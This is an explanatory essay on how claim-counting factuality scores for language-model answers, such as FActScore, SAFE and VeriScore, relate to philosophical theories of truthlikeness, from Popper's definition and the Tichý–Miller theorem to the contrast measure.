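# Measuring how close a model's answer is to the truth: claim-counting scores and truthlikeness theory

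## What do claim-counting scores measure, and what does closeness to the truth add?

Truthlikeness, also called verisimilitude, is the closeness of a statement, true or false, to the whole truth about a question. For example, the solar system has 8 planets, so "there are 9 planets" and "there are 9 billion planets" are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth. True statements also differ in truthlikeness. "There are between 7 and 9 planets" leaves only three possible numbers, while "there are at least 0 planets" gives almost no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), the source of the planet example, also compares "the number of planets is either less than or greater than 9", which is true, with its denial, "there are 9 planets", which is false but arguably closer to the whole truth.

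Philosophers of science began studying closeness to the truth in the early 1960s, starting with Karl Popper. By then, many of them had accepted that past scientific theories are certainly false, strictly speaking, and that present ones probably are too. If science still makes progress, some false theories must be closer to the truth than others, so philosophers needed to define "closer".

People who evaluate large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) face a similar problem. When a model writes a biography several paragraphs long, the text is rarely entirely true or entirely false. Even single sentences can be mixed. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies and found that 40% of the sentences combined supported pieces with unsupported ones. They therefore split each answer into short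 claims, checked each claim against a source and reported the share that passed. Most later tools for evaluating long answers use some version of this method. In this report, a claim-counting score is any figure of this kind.

Nobody seems to have published work that directly connects claim-counting scores to truthlikeness theory. Anyone who wants to know whether counting claims measures closeness to the truth has to derive the comparison from each side's definitions.

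### True, probable, vague and close

Plain truth has no degrees, so "There are 9 planets" and "there are 9 billion planets" are equally false. Truthlikeness does have degrees, and it measures how close a statement is to the whole truth, which is the complete true answer to every basic question in the domain. Many statements about the planets are true, but there is only one whole truth about them, and a true statement can still be far from it.

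High probability is easy to confuse with closeness to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* shows how much the two can differ. The statement that there are at least 0 planets has the highest possible probability. Suppose an astronomer who knows some truths for certain adds further true claims that go beyond them. Each addition makes the total less probable, because more of it could be wrong, but may well bring it closer to the whole truth. The whole truth itself is the least probable of all the true statements, even though no statement is closer to the truth. Probability measures how far something seems true on the evidence, while truthlikeness measures how far it resembles what is in fact the case. An answer made up only of claims that a model is nearly certain of can therefore be a poor approximation to the truth, because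 it contains so little.

Closeness to the truth is also different from vagueness. Suppose Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is precise and clearly false, but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is a borderline case, which a philosopher who believes in degrees of truth might rate more true than false. But it says much less about Alan's height than the precise falsehood does, and it is further from the whole truth.

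### A model with eight worlds

Philosophers test definitions of truthlikeness on a toy example about the weather, which Pavel Tichý used in 1974. The example has three yes-or-no questions: is it hot, is it rainy, and is it windy? A basic claim answers one of these questions and is logically independent of the answers to the others. "It is hot" and "it is not windy" are basic claims. "It is hot or rainy" is not, because it answers neither question.

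A world is one complete way things could be, with an answer to every basic question. Three questions with two answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. Suppose that in fact it is hot, rainy and windy. Then the whole truth is the statement "it is hot, rainy and windy", and the worlds look like this:

| World | Hot? | Rainy? | Windy? | Differences from the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
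| 2 | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 2 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 3 |

The last column shows the simplest measure of distance between worlds, the number of questions on which they disagree. This measure fits how most people would judge three false forecasts. "Cold, rainy and windy" is wrong on one question, "cold, dry and windy" on two, and "cold, dry and still" on all three, so their distances from the truth are 1, 2 and 3.

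Most statements allow more than one world. "It is hot" allows the four worlds in the upper half of the table, and "it is hot and rainy" allows two of them. A statement can miss the whole truth in two ways. It can allow other worlds besides the actual one, as "it is hot" does. Or it can rule out the actual world, as "it is hot, rainy and still" does, because one of its three claims is false.

Philosophers disagree about how to decide which of two statements like those is closer to the whole truth. On the content approach, the answer depends only on whether each statement is true and how much it says. On the consequence approach, it depends on the balance of each statement's relevant true and false consequences. On the likeness approach, it depends on how similar the worlds that each statement allows are to the actual one.

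### From an answer to a score

A scoring program turns an answer into a number in five steps, and it leaves most of the work to a second language model.

The first step is to extract claims. The second model receives the answer and some worked examples, and returns a list of short statements. Min and colleagues called these atomic facts, each "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". "Extracted claim" is a safer name, because the statements are often not fully atomic. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example from a rival program. From one passage, the program extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three. Basic claims in the weather model never overlap like this. For example, "it is hot" implies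 nothing about rain.

Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. An early extractor returned "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun does no harm if the program checks the claim against one known Wikipedia page, but it makes the claim useless as a web search query, so later programs replace "His" with the actor's name.

The program then retrieves evidence about each claim, either from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search. A model compares each claim with its evidence and outputs a verdict. In the final step, aggregation, the program counts the verdicts, combines the counts into one score for each answer, and averages the scores across answers.

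The verdict concerns support, which is not the same as truth. Song and colleagues had human annotators judge 320 claims against web search results. The results supported 176 and contradicted only 9. The other 135 were inconclusive, nearly always because the search results didn't address some part of the claim. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single class, "unsupported". They also searched further by hand for 15 of the inconclusive claims. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, and could not settle the rest. So for most unsupported claims, the search found nothing decisive, and some of these claims may be true. Truthlikeness depends on what is true, whether or not it appears on a web page. Anyone who reads a claim-counting score as a measure of closeness to the truth must therefore assume that the evidence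 is good enough for support to stand in for truth.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three programs from 2023 and 2024 established the standard approach to claim counting. The first, FActScore, is the share of an answer's atomic facts that a chosen source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. Before automating the scoring, Min and colleagues had people do it. They asked three commercial systems of the day for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers then corrected the lists of facts and labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%. Two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed in 96% of cases for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

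Those figures are high partly because of the choice of task. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but a question about the causes of a war would not.

Human checking cost $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator and reported an error rate below 2%. That rate is for the variant of the estimator that did best on each system. The variant that missed by 1.4 points on InstructGPT and 0.4 on ChatGPT missed by 9.9 on PerplexityAI. The error is also the gap between the estimator's average and the human average, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel. By the same measure, tossing a coin for every fact would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points. Min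 and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better, but a smaller model often came closer to the human average because its mistakes were evenly split between the two directions. A low error of this kind is therefore good evidence about rankings and averages but weak evidence that any single verdict is right.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE and LongFact, a set of GPT-4-written prompts on 38 topics. SAFE kept FActScore's extraction prompt, added steps to rewrite vague references and drop claims irrelevant to the question, and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Its more lasting change was to make the score depend on the number of supported claims in an answer as well as their share of all claims. Huang and Chen (2024) followed SAFE's procedure in *FactAlign* by adding a line to every prompt that asked for as many details and examples as possible. To save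 money, they searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Their counts still correlated with SAFE's, at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

SAFE is widely used, but the evidence that it agrees with human judges is limited. According to Song and colleagues, its developers compared it with human labels only on FActScore's biographies. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's claim extraction on five other texts, the relevance step discarded 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of those were relevant.

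Song and colleagues built VeriScore to fix problems with claim extraction. It extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state, and ignores advice, opinion and fiction. It processes each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Three raters compared its claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to look for the list with the least unverifiable content and SAFE ran without its relevance step. Three annotators also gave verdicts on the same 50 claims and agreed unanimously on 82% of them. The best freely available verifier that Song and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.84 against human labels, where 1 would be perfect.

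### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Developers still use the prompts from these projects, often with different methods for extracting and checking claims. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took questions from LongFact and FActScore and had its reasoning model o3 list every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Further copies of o3, equipped with a browser, then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. This made relevance part of the extraction step and separated false claims from those the grader could not settle. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a different grader, which agreed with human reviewers on factuality 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. If that is right, as it may well be, agreement with human reviewers is a doubtful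 way to evaluate graders this strong.

Academic work has gone mostly into more efficient searching and better verdicts. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to run the whole process. It groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. Their best version made about 3 searches per answer, against 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. On a benchmark with human labels, SAFE accepted 66% of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, VeriScore 50%, FActScore 47%, and their own program 36%. Accepting unsupported claims inflates every score that depends on these verdicts, especially for the answers with the most mistakes.

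Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, question the first step, breaking an answer into claims. Their program checks whole sentences and breaks up only those in which the named things form a long chain or fall into unconnected groups. They found that SAFE extracted 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34 and a newer program called FastFact 17 from the same set of answers, so the number that all these scores divide by varies widely between programs. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for news answers, the extractor deliberately proposes too many claims. A filter then keeps those that stand alone, are specific enough to check, make one assertion and preserve the original meaning. The developers calibrated the judge, an agent built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, on about 200 claims labelled by expert fact-checkers and tested it on about 300 more.

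In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to compare five ways of training models to be more factual. They noticed that it gives credit for any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the prompt. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

At least one developer now reports the share of answers with errors instead of a share of claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes its factuality figures from conversations in which users had flagged an error. It reports how often the new model's answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. On the first measure, an answer with one error in forty claims counts the same as an answer that is entirely wrong.

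### Two formulas and two answers

For all the changes in machinery, the arithmetic at the end of a claim-counting pipeline has hardly moved. Let T be the number of claims that the program extracts from an answer and S the number that it judges supported. Factual precision is the share of supported claims:

P = S / T

FActScore is an average of this quantity, so a model that writes one safe sentence and stops gets full marks, and a model that declines to answer drops out of the average. Min and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and recommended reporting the share of refusals and the number of facts alongside the score. The same weakness matters in training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for its VeriScore precision, with extra terms for detail and relevance to keep the answers from becoming too short.

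SAFE's remedy was a second quantity, which evaluators call recall:

R = min(1, S / K)

Here K is a number of supported claims that counts as enough. Recall grows with each supported claim until there are K of them and then stays at 1. The score F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, an average that stays near the lower of them:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

When S is no larger than K, this simplifies to 2S / (T + K). Above K it becomes 2S / (S + T).

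R reaches its maximum once an answer contains any K supported claims, whichever questions those claims address. "Recall" is a loose name for this, because in other fields recall is the share of relevant items that were found, and computing it requires a list of those items, which doesn't exist here. The value of K also varies between papers. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers for a type of prompt, which gave 11 for everyday chatbot requests and 32 for LongFact. Amatya and colleagues used 20 for biographies and 19 for their other long prompts, and Huang and Chen used 100.

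Precision and F1@K both miss the distinctions that truthlikeness is about. With K set to 1, an answer whose only claim is "there are 8 planets" scores 1 on both. So does "there are at least 0 planets", if the extractor lets it through. Similar claims do get through, since Song and colleagues found "3.2 is a number" among the claims SAFE extracted. "There are 9 planets" and "there are 9 billion planets" both score 0. The scores therefore don't separate an informative truth from a trivial one, or a near miss from a huge error. Near misses also occur in real model output. Among PerplexityAI's errors, Min and colleagues list the claim that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, when the year was 2020. This error counts the same as an invented citizenship would.

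Near misses aside, there is still the question of how to weigh what an answer gets right against what it gets wrong and what it never mentions. Suppose a prompt raises 20 basic questions, every extracted claim is a basic claim, and the checker makes no mistakes. Answer A makes 4 claims, all of them true. Answer B makes 16 claims, of which 14 are true and 2 are false. With K = 14 the figures are these:

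| | Claims (T) | True (S) | Precision | Recall term | F1@14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Answer B | 16 | 14 | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

A scores higher on precision, but B scores much higher on F1@14. The F1 ordering depends on K. At K = 4, A's precision and recall term are both full, so it scores 1.0 and beats B, which still scores 0.93. B leads when K is 5 or more. Under VeriScore's rule, K depends on how much the other models in the comparison wrote, so answers unrelated to A and B can determine which of the two ranks higher.

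In production systems, too, a lower error rate can come with fewer correct claims. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 release, 9.6% of the claims made by the model gpt-5-main are incorrect, against 12.9% for its predecessor GPT-4o. But gpt-5-main also makes fewer correct claims per answer, 5.9 against 6.8. If each model's typical answer matched these averages, F1@K would rank gpt-5-main higher with K = 5 and GPT-4o higher with K = 7.

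We can also compare A and B by the worlds they leave open. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 worlds. Answer A leaves 65,536 of them open, including the actual world but also one that differs from it on 16 questions. Answer B leaves only 16 open. These don't include the actual world, but each differs from it on only 2 to 6 questions. A reader who believes A believes nothing false but knows little, while a reader who believes B is wrong about two things and right about fourteen. Precision ranks A higher, and F1@14 ranks B higher. Which ranking, if either, tracks closeness to the truth?

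## Why not count every true and false statement that an answer implies?

Karl Popper also wanted to weigh what a theory gets right against what it gets wrong. His definition in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) covers every statement that a theory implies, not just the claims that someone writes down. For example, "it is cold and rainy" implies "it is cold", "it is rainy or windy" and many other statements. Including them all avoids the awkward job of deciding which claims belong on the list. But the definition fails, and the way it fails helps explain how claim counting works.

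### Popper's definition

Popper divided the logical consequences of a theory into its truth content, which is the set of true consequences, and its falsity content, which is the set of false ones. Suppose a forecaster in the weather model predicts "cold, rainy and windy" when it is actually hot, rainy and windy. The truth content of this forecast includes "it is rainy" and "it is hot or rainy", and its falsity content includes "it is cold" and "it is cold and rainy". A false theory always has both kinds of content, but a true theory has no falsity content because nothing false follows from a truth.

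Popper's rule, which Johansson quotes in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016), is that theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if B has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content. "More" means that one set contains the whole of the other and something besides. With the subscripts T and F for truth content and falsity content, B is closer than A if

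A_T ⊆ B_T and B_F ⊆ A_F,

and at least one of the two sets on the right is strictly larger. Popper also suggested a numerical version, a measure of truth content minus a measure of falsity content, for cases in which somebody can measure them.

The rule gives sensible results for true theories. None of them has any falsity content, so the one that implies more is closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this principle the value of content for truths. The whole truth therefore ranks highest, and logical truths such as "it is hot or it is not hot" rank lowest. Factual precision violates the principle, and F1@K satisfies it only until an answer reaches K claims.

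### The Tichý–Miller theorem

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Oddie's *Popper on Truthlikeness* (1986) also mentions a 1974 paper by Harris and an unpublished 1970 proof by Carl Hempel of a version for theories with finitely many axioms.

In the proof, we try to improve the false theory "it is cold" by adding a truth, "it is rainy". The result, "it is cold and rainy", has a new true consequence, "it is rainy". But it also has a new false one, "it is cold and rainy" itself, which doesn't follow from "it is cold".

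The same thing happens with any two false theories. Suppose B implies a truth t that A does not. Since B is false, it also implies some falsehood f, so it implies "t and f", which is false because f is. A cannot imply "t and f", because then it would also imply t. So B cannot have more truth content than A without also implying a falsehood that A does not.

Removing a falsehood doesn't help either. "It is cold and dry" implies the falsehood "it is dry". Weakening the theory to "it is cold" removes this falsehood, but it also removes the truth "if it is cold, it is dry". That statement is true because it is hot, and logicians count an if-statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

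In general, suppose A implies a falsehood f that B does not, and let g be any falsehood that B still implies. "If g then f" is true, because g is false. A implies it, because A implies f. B cannot imply it, because B implies g and would then have to imply f too. So a false B can drop one of A's falsehoods only by also losing one of A's truths. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) sets out this proof and compares the situation Popper had in mind, in which one false theory is closer to the truth than another, to an impossible drawing by Escher.

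The problem is easier to see if we count consequences in the weather model. If logically equivalent statements count as one, the eight worlds give 2⁸ = 256 different statements, one for each set of worlds. One statement implies another if the second allows every world the first allows.

| Statement | Worlds it allows | True consequences | False consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy (the whole truth) | 1 | 128 | 0 |
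| hot and rainy | 2 | 64 | 0 |
| hot | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| hot or not hot | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| cold | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| cold and rainy | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| cold and dry | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| cold, dry and still | 1 | 64 | 64 |

Every false statement has as many true consequences as false ones, because its consequences come in pairs that differ only in whether they allow the actual world. The one that allows it is true and the other is false. For example, if the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, the false statement "it is cold" pairs with the true statement "either it is cold, or it is hot, rainy and windy".

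So a forecast that is wrong about one thing gets the same counts as one that is wrong about everything. If a scoring program could check every consequence of an answer, factual precision would be 1 for any answer without errors and exactly 0.5 for any answer with at least one, whether it was wrong on one of 20 questions or on all 20.

Popper's definition also never ranks a false theory above a true one, not even above a logical truth. This is hard to accept, because Newton's mechanics is strictly false but surely closer to the truth than "either it is hot or it is not". The definition also cannot rank answer A, with its 4 true claims, against answer B, with 14 true claims and 2 false ones. B cannot be closer to the truth because it implies falsehoods and A implies none, and A cannot be closer because B implies truths that A does not.

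Popper accepted that the definition was a mistake. In a 1982 passage that Johansson quotes, he argued that people can talk sensibly about closeness to the truth without formally defining it. Johansson agrees, and compares it to wealth. People judged some countries richer than others long before economists constructed an index, and they can argue about whether national product per head or the Human Development Index is the better measure only because they already have an informal idea of what it should capture. I think that is a fair defence of the concept, but developers of scoring programs are building an index, so they have to choose a formula.

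*Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude* (Fine, 2019) reads Popper's definition more favourably, as a "structural or Pareto criterion" rather than a substantive one. A Pareto criterion ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. On that reading, Popper's rule may be perfectly reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which respects to compare.

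### Truth content alone

After the theorem, Popper was tempted to ignore falsity content and compare truth content alone. On this version, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies every truth the other implies and at least one more. Some false theories then become comparable. For example, "cold and rainy" counts as closer to the truth than "cold". Answer B also ranks above answer A, provided that A's four claims are among B's fourteen true ones.

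The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that even on this version no falsehood is closer to the truth than a tautology (a statement that is true whatever the facts are). That doesn't seem right, because the falsehood "it is cold" implies the truth "it is cold or rainy", while a tautology implies only other tautologies.

The main problem is that each mistake added to a false answer also adds true consequences. In the table, "cold, dry and still" has 64 true consequences and "cold" has only 8, although the longer forecast adds two more mistakes. One of the additional truths is "it is hot or dry". It is true because it is hot, but it follows from the forecast only because of the mistaken claim that it is dry. As a result, when one false theory implies another, the first always counts as at least as close to the truth as the second, however wrong its additional claims are.

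This is the child's play objection. Once a scientist knows that a theory is false, they could easily improve it by adding any arbitrary claim. In the encyclopedia's example, the false statement that there are nine planets would count as closer to the truth with the addition "and all of them are made of green cheese". The same problem arises with answer B, which leaves 4 of the 20 questions unanswered. If the model answered those with 4 false claims, B would have 6 errors instead of 2, and its truth content would grow.

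### Measuring content by possibilities

Some later philosophers kept Popper's idea of content but measured it with sets of possibilities instead of sets of sentences. Miller and Theo Kuipers both used the symmetric difference, which is the set of everything that belongs to exactly one of two sets. The larger the symmetric difference between the possibilities a theory allows and those the truth allows, the further the theory is from the truth.

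If the truth is a single world and every world has equal weight, a true statement that allows n worlds is at distance n − 1, because it allows n − 1 worlds too many. A false statement that allows n worlds is at distance n + 1, because all n are wrong and the actual world is missing. "Hot" is then at distance 3, and both "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" are at distance 2. This measure therefore places a forecast that is wrong about everything closer to the truth than a true one. With 20 questions, answer A is at distance 65,535, answer B at 17, and an answer that gets all 20 questions wrong at 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that symmetric differences of this kind give nearly the same results as truth content alone, so the child's play objection applies again.

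*Naive and Refined Truth Approximation* (Kuipers, 1992) avoids this by defining the truth as the set of all physically possible states rather than as one world. Its example is an electric circuit with four switches and a bulb. The bulb lights exactly when switch 4 is on and either switch 3 is on or switches 1 and 2 are both on. Each switch can be on or off and the bulb can be lit or unlit, so there are 32 conceivable states, of which 16 are physically possible. A theory about the circuit makes a mistake each time it excludes a possible state or allows an impossible one. Theory Y is closer to the truth than theory X if X makes all of Y's mistakes and at least one more.

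This definition can rank false theories. Let X be the theory that the bulb lights exactly when switch 3 is on, and Y the theory that it lights exactly when switches 3 and 4 are both on. Y is wrong only about the setting in which switches 1, 2 and 4 are on and 3 is off. It makes two mistakes there, because it excludes the bulb being lit, which is possible, and allows it to be unlit, which is not. X makes the same two mistakes and eight more, because it is also wrong about the four settings in which switch 3 is on and switch 4 is off. Y is therefore closer to the truth.

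The Tichý–Miller theorem doesn't block this comparison, because each theory amounts to a list of 32 verdicts, one for each state, and Kuipers compares only the mistakes on that list, not what follows from combinations of verdicts. In this respect his definition resembles a claim-counting score.

### Ten planets and ten billion planets

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the content approach fails because it relies only on truth value and content. "There are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" are both false and about equally informative, since each gives a single number, so a measure based only on truth value and content cannot separate them. Under such a measure, "there are eight planets" would also be no further from the truth if there were a thousand planets than if there were nine.

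There is also no good rule for how content should affect the closeness of false statements to the truth. More content doesn't always help, and it doesn't always hurt. "The moon is made of green cheese" has more content than "the moon is made of green cheese or Dutch gouda", but neither is closer to the truth. In the weather model, adding "hot and rainy" to the false claim "it is still" brings it closer to the truth, while adding "cold and dry" takes it further away.

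Claim-counting scores avoid part of this problem. The content approach treats a whole answer as one statement, which is false if any part of it is false. A claim-counting program splits the answer into separate claims, so it counts two true claims in "cold, rainy and windy" and none in "cold, dry and still". It can therefore distinguish two forecasts that the content approach cannot. But the problem remains within a single claim, because the program only marks each claim true or false.

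Kuipers recognised a similar weakness in his own definition. In the 1992 paper, he calls it "naive" because it treats all wrongly allowed possibilities as equally bad, and admits that it doesn't seem to fit any real case of scientific progress. Scientists usually improve a theory by replacing mistaken models with less mistaken ones. For example, van der Waals's correction of the ideal gas law is still an idealisation, but its models resemble real gases more closely. Kuipers therefore added a refined definition that accounts for how similar one possibility is to another.

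He later changed what counts as a theory, too. In *Models, postulates, and generalized nomic truth approximation* (Kuipers, 2016), a theory has postulates, which exclude some possibilities, and models, which represent others as real possibilities. It can leave the rest unclassified. This suits a chatbot's answer better than the circuit theories do, because an answer usually leaves many questions open. Kuipers's *Refined Nomic Truth Approximation by Revising Models and Postulates* (2018) then added similarity to this version too. Similarity lets a near miss count for more than a wild error, but the measure then needs a distance between possibilities in addition to content and truth value.

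### Why informative truths should score higher

Truthlikeness still depends on content as well as truth, as Cevolani explains in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information* (2011). In the weather model, "it is hot" and "it is hot and rainy" are equally accurate, but the longer statement is more informative and closer to the whole truth. "It is hot" and "it is dry" are equally informative, but only the first is true. A measure of accuracy alone would score a tautology as high as the whole truth, and a measure of content alone would score a contradiction highest, because a contradiction excludes every world. Cevolani concludes that truthlikeness should increase with content among true statements but need not among false ones.

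Popper and Miller relied more on general principles like this one than on intuitions about particular cases. They thought that scientists want informative theories, and that a definition of closeness to the truth should fit that aim even if some of its results look odd. Tichý instead started from cases that seem clear and rejected definitions that get them wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the principle even when it is limited to truths. There are 8 planets, so "between 10 and 20" is false, and narrowing it step by step to "exactly 20" makes it more informative but takes it further from the truth. Adding "or exactly 8" to every statement in the series makes them all true. According to the encyclopedia, it would be strange if these truths moved steadily closer to the truth while the very similar falsehoods moved away from it.

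I don't find this decisive. "8 or 20" seems better than a list of twelve candidates, because it leaves only two and one of them is right. The dispute is also limited to statements with "or" in them. When an answer is a plain list of true basic claims, adding another true basic claim brings it closer to the truth on every definition discussed so far, including Popper's. A score that stays the same after such additions, as precision does, is hard to defend as a measure of truthlikeness.

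Content differs from the number of claims. Cevolani describes a standard measure of content, the share of all possible worlds that a statement excludes. With 20 yes-or-no questions, one basic claim excludes half of the worlds and four exclude 94%, so the remaining sixteen can add only 6 percentage points. On this measure, answer A has nearly as much content as the whole truth. Counting basic claims instead gives each question equal weight and gives A credit for 4 out of 20, which seems closer to what a reader would want to know.

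### Why a short list escapes the theorem

"Cold, rainy and windy" has 128 different consequences, and a scoring program would normally list three of them. Claim counting avoids the Tichý–Miller theorem because it leaves out the consequences used in the proof. When a forecaster adds "it is rainy" to "it is cold", the list gains a true claim. The answer also gains a false consequence, "it is cold and rainy", but this isn't on the list, so it doesn't lower the score. When a forecaster withdraws "it is dry" from "it is cold and dry", the answer loses the true consequence "if it is cold, it is dry". No extractor would have listed that consequence, so losing it doesn't lower the score either.

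The arithmetic of the score plays no part in this escape, and it works just as well with a bad list. Take the forecast "cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything. It implies each of these statements:

- It is hot or dry.
- It is rainy or still.
- It is windy or cold.

All three are true, so a program that extracted them would give the forecast a factual precision of 1. If it extracted "it is cold", "it is dry" and "it is still" instead, the precision would be 0. The forecast implies every statement in both lists. Only the extractor's instructions and worked examples rule out the strange list.

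Some philosophers have similarly kept Popper's comparison of true and false consequences but restricted it to the relevant ones. In a passage that Johansson quotes, Keuth objected in 2000 that such a drastic restriction makes the resulting definitions of truthlikeness irrelevant for scientific purposes. That may be a serious problem in physics, where scientists often test a theory through consequences far removed from its basic laws. It matters less for a biography, because readers mostly take away the claims on the page, though a poor choice of claims to count would still make the score a poor measure.

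## When is counting claims a sound measure of closeness to the truth?

Supporters of the consequence approach have proposed exact rules for which of a theory's consequences to count. Under one of these rules, counting claims correctly measures truthlikeness, but only for certain answers.

### Which consequences are relevant

"It is dry" implies "it is hot or dry", and the inference would still hold if we replaced "hot" with anything else. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, who proposed this approach in 1987, call a consequence irrelevant if it contains a part that can be replaced in this way. They also exclude consequences that are equivalent to a conjunction of shorter ones, such as "it is cold and dry". The remaining consequences are the theory's relevant elements, as defined in *Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness* (Vignero and Wenmackers, 2021).

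The relevant elements of "cold, dry and still" are "it is cold", "it is dry" and "it is still", all of which are false. The rule also excludes the consequences that caused the problem in the Tichý–Miller proof. It excludes "it is cold and rainy" because that only joins two shorter claims, and "if it is cold, it is dry" because that follows from "it is dry" whatever condition follows the "if".

A relevance rule can also exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that the relevant consequences together be equivalent to the original theory, so that someone could rebuild the theory from them alone. Relevant elements pass this test in the weather model. A claim extractor passes the same test if a reader could reconstruct the factual content of an answer from the extracted claims alone. VeriScore's extractor drops opinions and advice, which does no harm on this test, but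 an extractor that dropped an "if" or an "unless" would fail it.

### The contrast measure

Cevolani, Crupi and Festa (2011), in *Verisimilitude and Belief Change for Conjunctive Theories*, use a stricter rule and count only basic claims. They call this the basic feature approach, because a theory's score depends only on what it implies about the basic features of the world. Suppose an answer makes T basic claims, of which S are true and F are false, in a domain with n basic questions. Its truthlikeness is then

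C = (S − φF) / n

This is the contrast measure. The penalty weight φ (phi) is a positive number, the number of true claims needed to offset one false claim. If φ is 3, for example, each false claim cancels three true ones. The name comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 contrast model, in which the similarity of two things depends on the features they share and those they don't.

If the weather is hot, rainy and windy and φ = 1, the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" scores 0.33, "cold, dry and windy" scores −0.33, and "cold, dry and still" scores −1. The whole truth scores 1, and an empty answer scores 0. The measure can therefore rank false forecasts, and it can place a mostly correct false forecast above an uninformative truth. It also avoids the child's play objection, because four wrong guesses at the questions answer B left open would lower B's score from 0.6 to 0.4.

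Cevolani (2017) points out in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox* that the measure is also additive. Each true basic claim contributes 1/n and each false one −φ/n, and the score of the whole answer is their sum. Scoring programs check claims one at a time and never evaluate the answer as a whole. This procedure would be unsound if truthlikeness depended on how the claims combined, which it does not for lists of basic claims.

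Philosophers who disagree about much else accept this way of ranking such lists. Cevolani and colleagues call the contrast measure a sort of "core theory", because measures by Kuipers, Oddie, Schurz and Weingartner, and several others rank lists of basic claims in the same way. Some of these measures come from the likeness approach, which starts from distances between worlds and doesn't count consequences. One exception is Ilkka Niiniluoto's preferred measure, which doesn't always treat an additional false claim as a loss. The agreement also covers only a small part of what people can say. In the weather model, 27 of the 256 possible statements are lists of basic claims (including the empty list), and philosophers mostly disagree about the others.

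### Precision is one of two factors

An answer with factual precision P has TP true claims and T(1 − P) false ones. Substituting these into the contrast measure gives

C = (T / n) × ((1 + φ)P − φ)

The first factor is the share of the basic questions that the answer addresses. The second depends only on precision and φ. Precision therefore measures one part of truthlikeness but not how much the answer covers. This comparison and the others with scoring formulas below are derived from the definitions.

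When two answers make the same number of basic claims about the same questions, the first factor is equal, so the answer with the higher precision is closer to the truth whatever the value of φ. FActScore ranks such answers soundly. It becomes unreliable when the answers differ in length, and more so when one model has learned to write less.

The second factor is zero when P equals φ / (1 + φ), which is 0.5 for φ = 1 and 0.83 for φ = 5. If a model's precision stays above that value, longer answers bring it closer to the truth. If it stays below, longer answers take it further away. (The same fraction is the threshold for deciding whether to assert an uncertain claim.)

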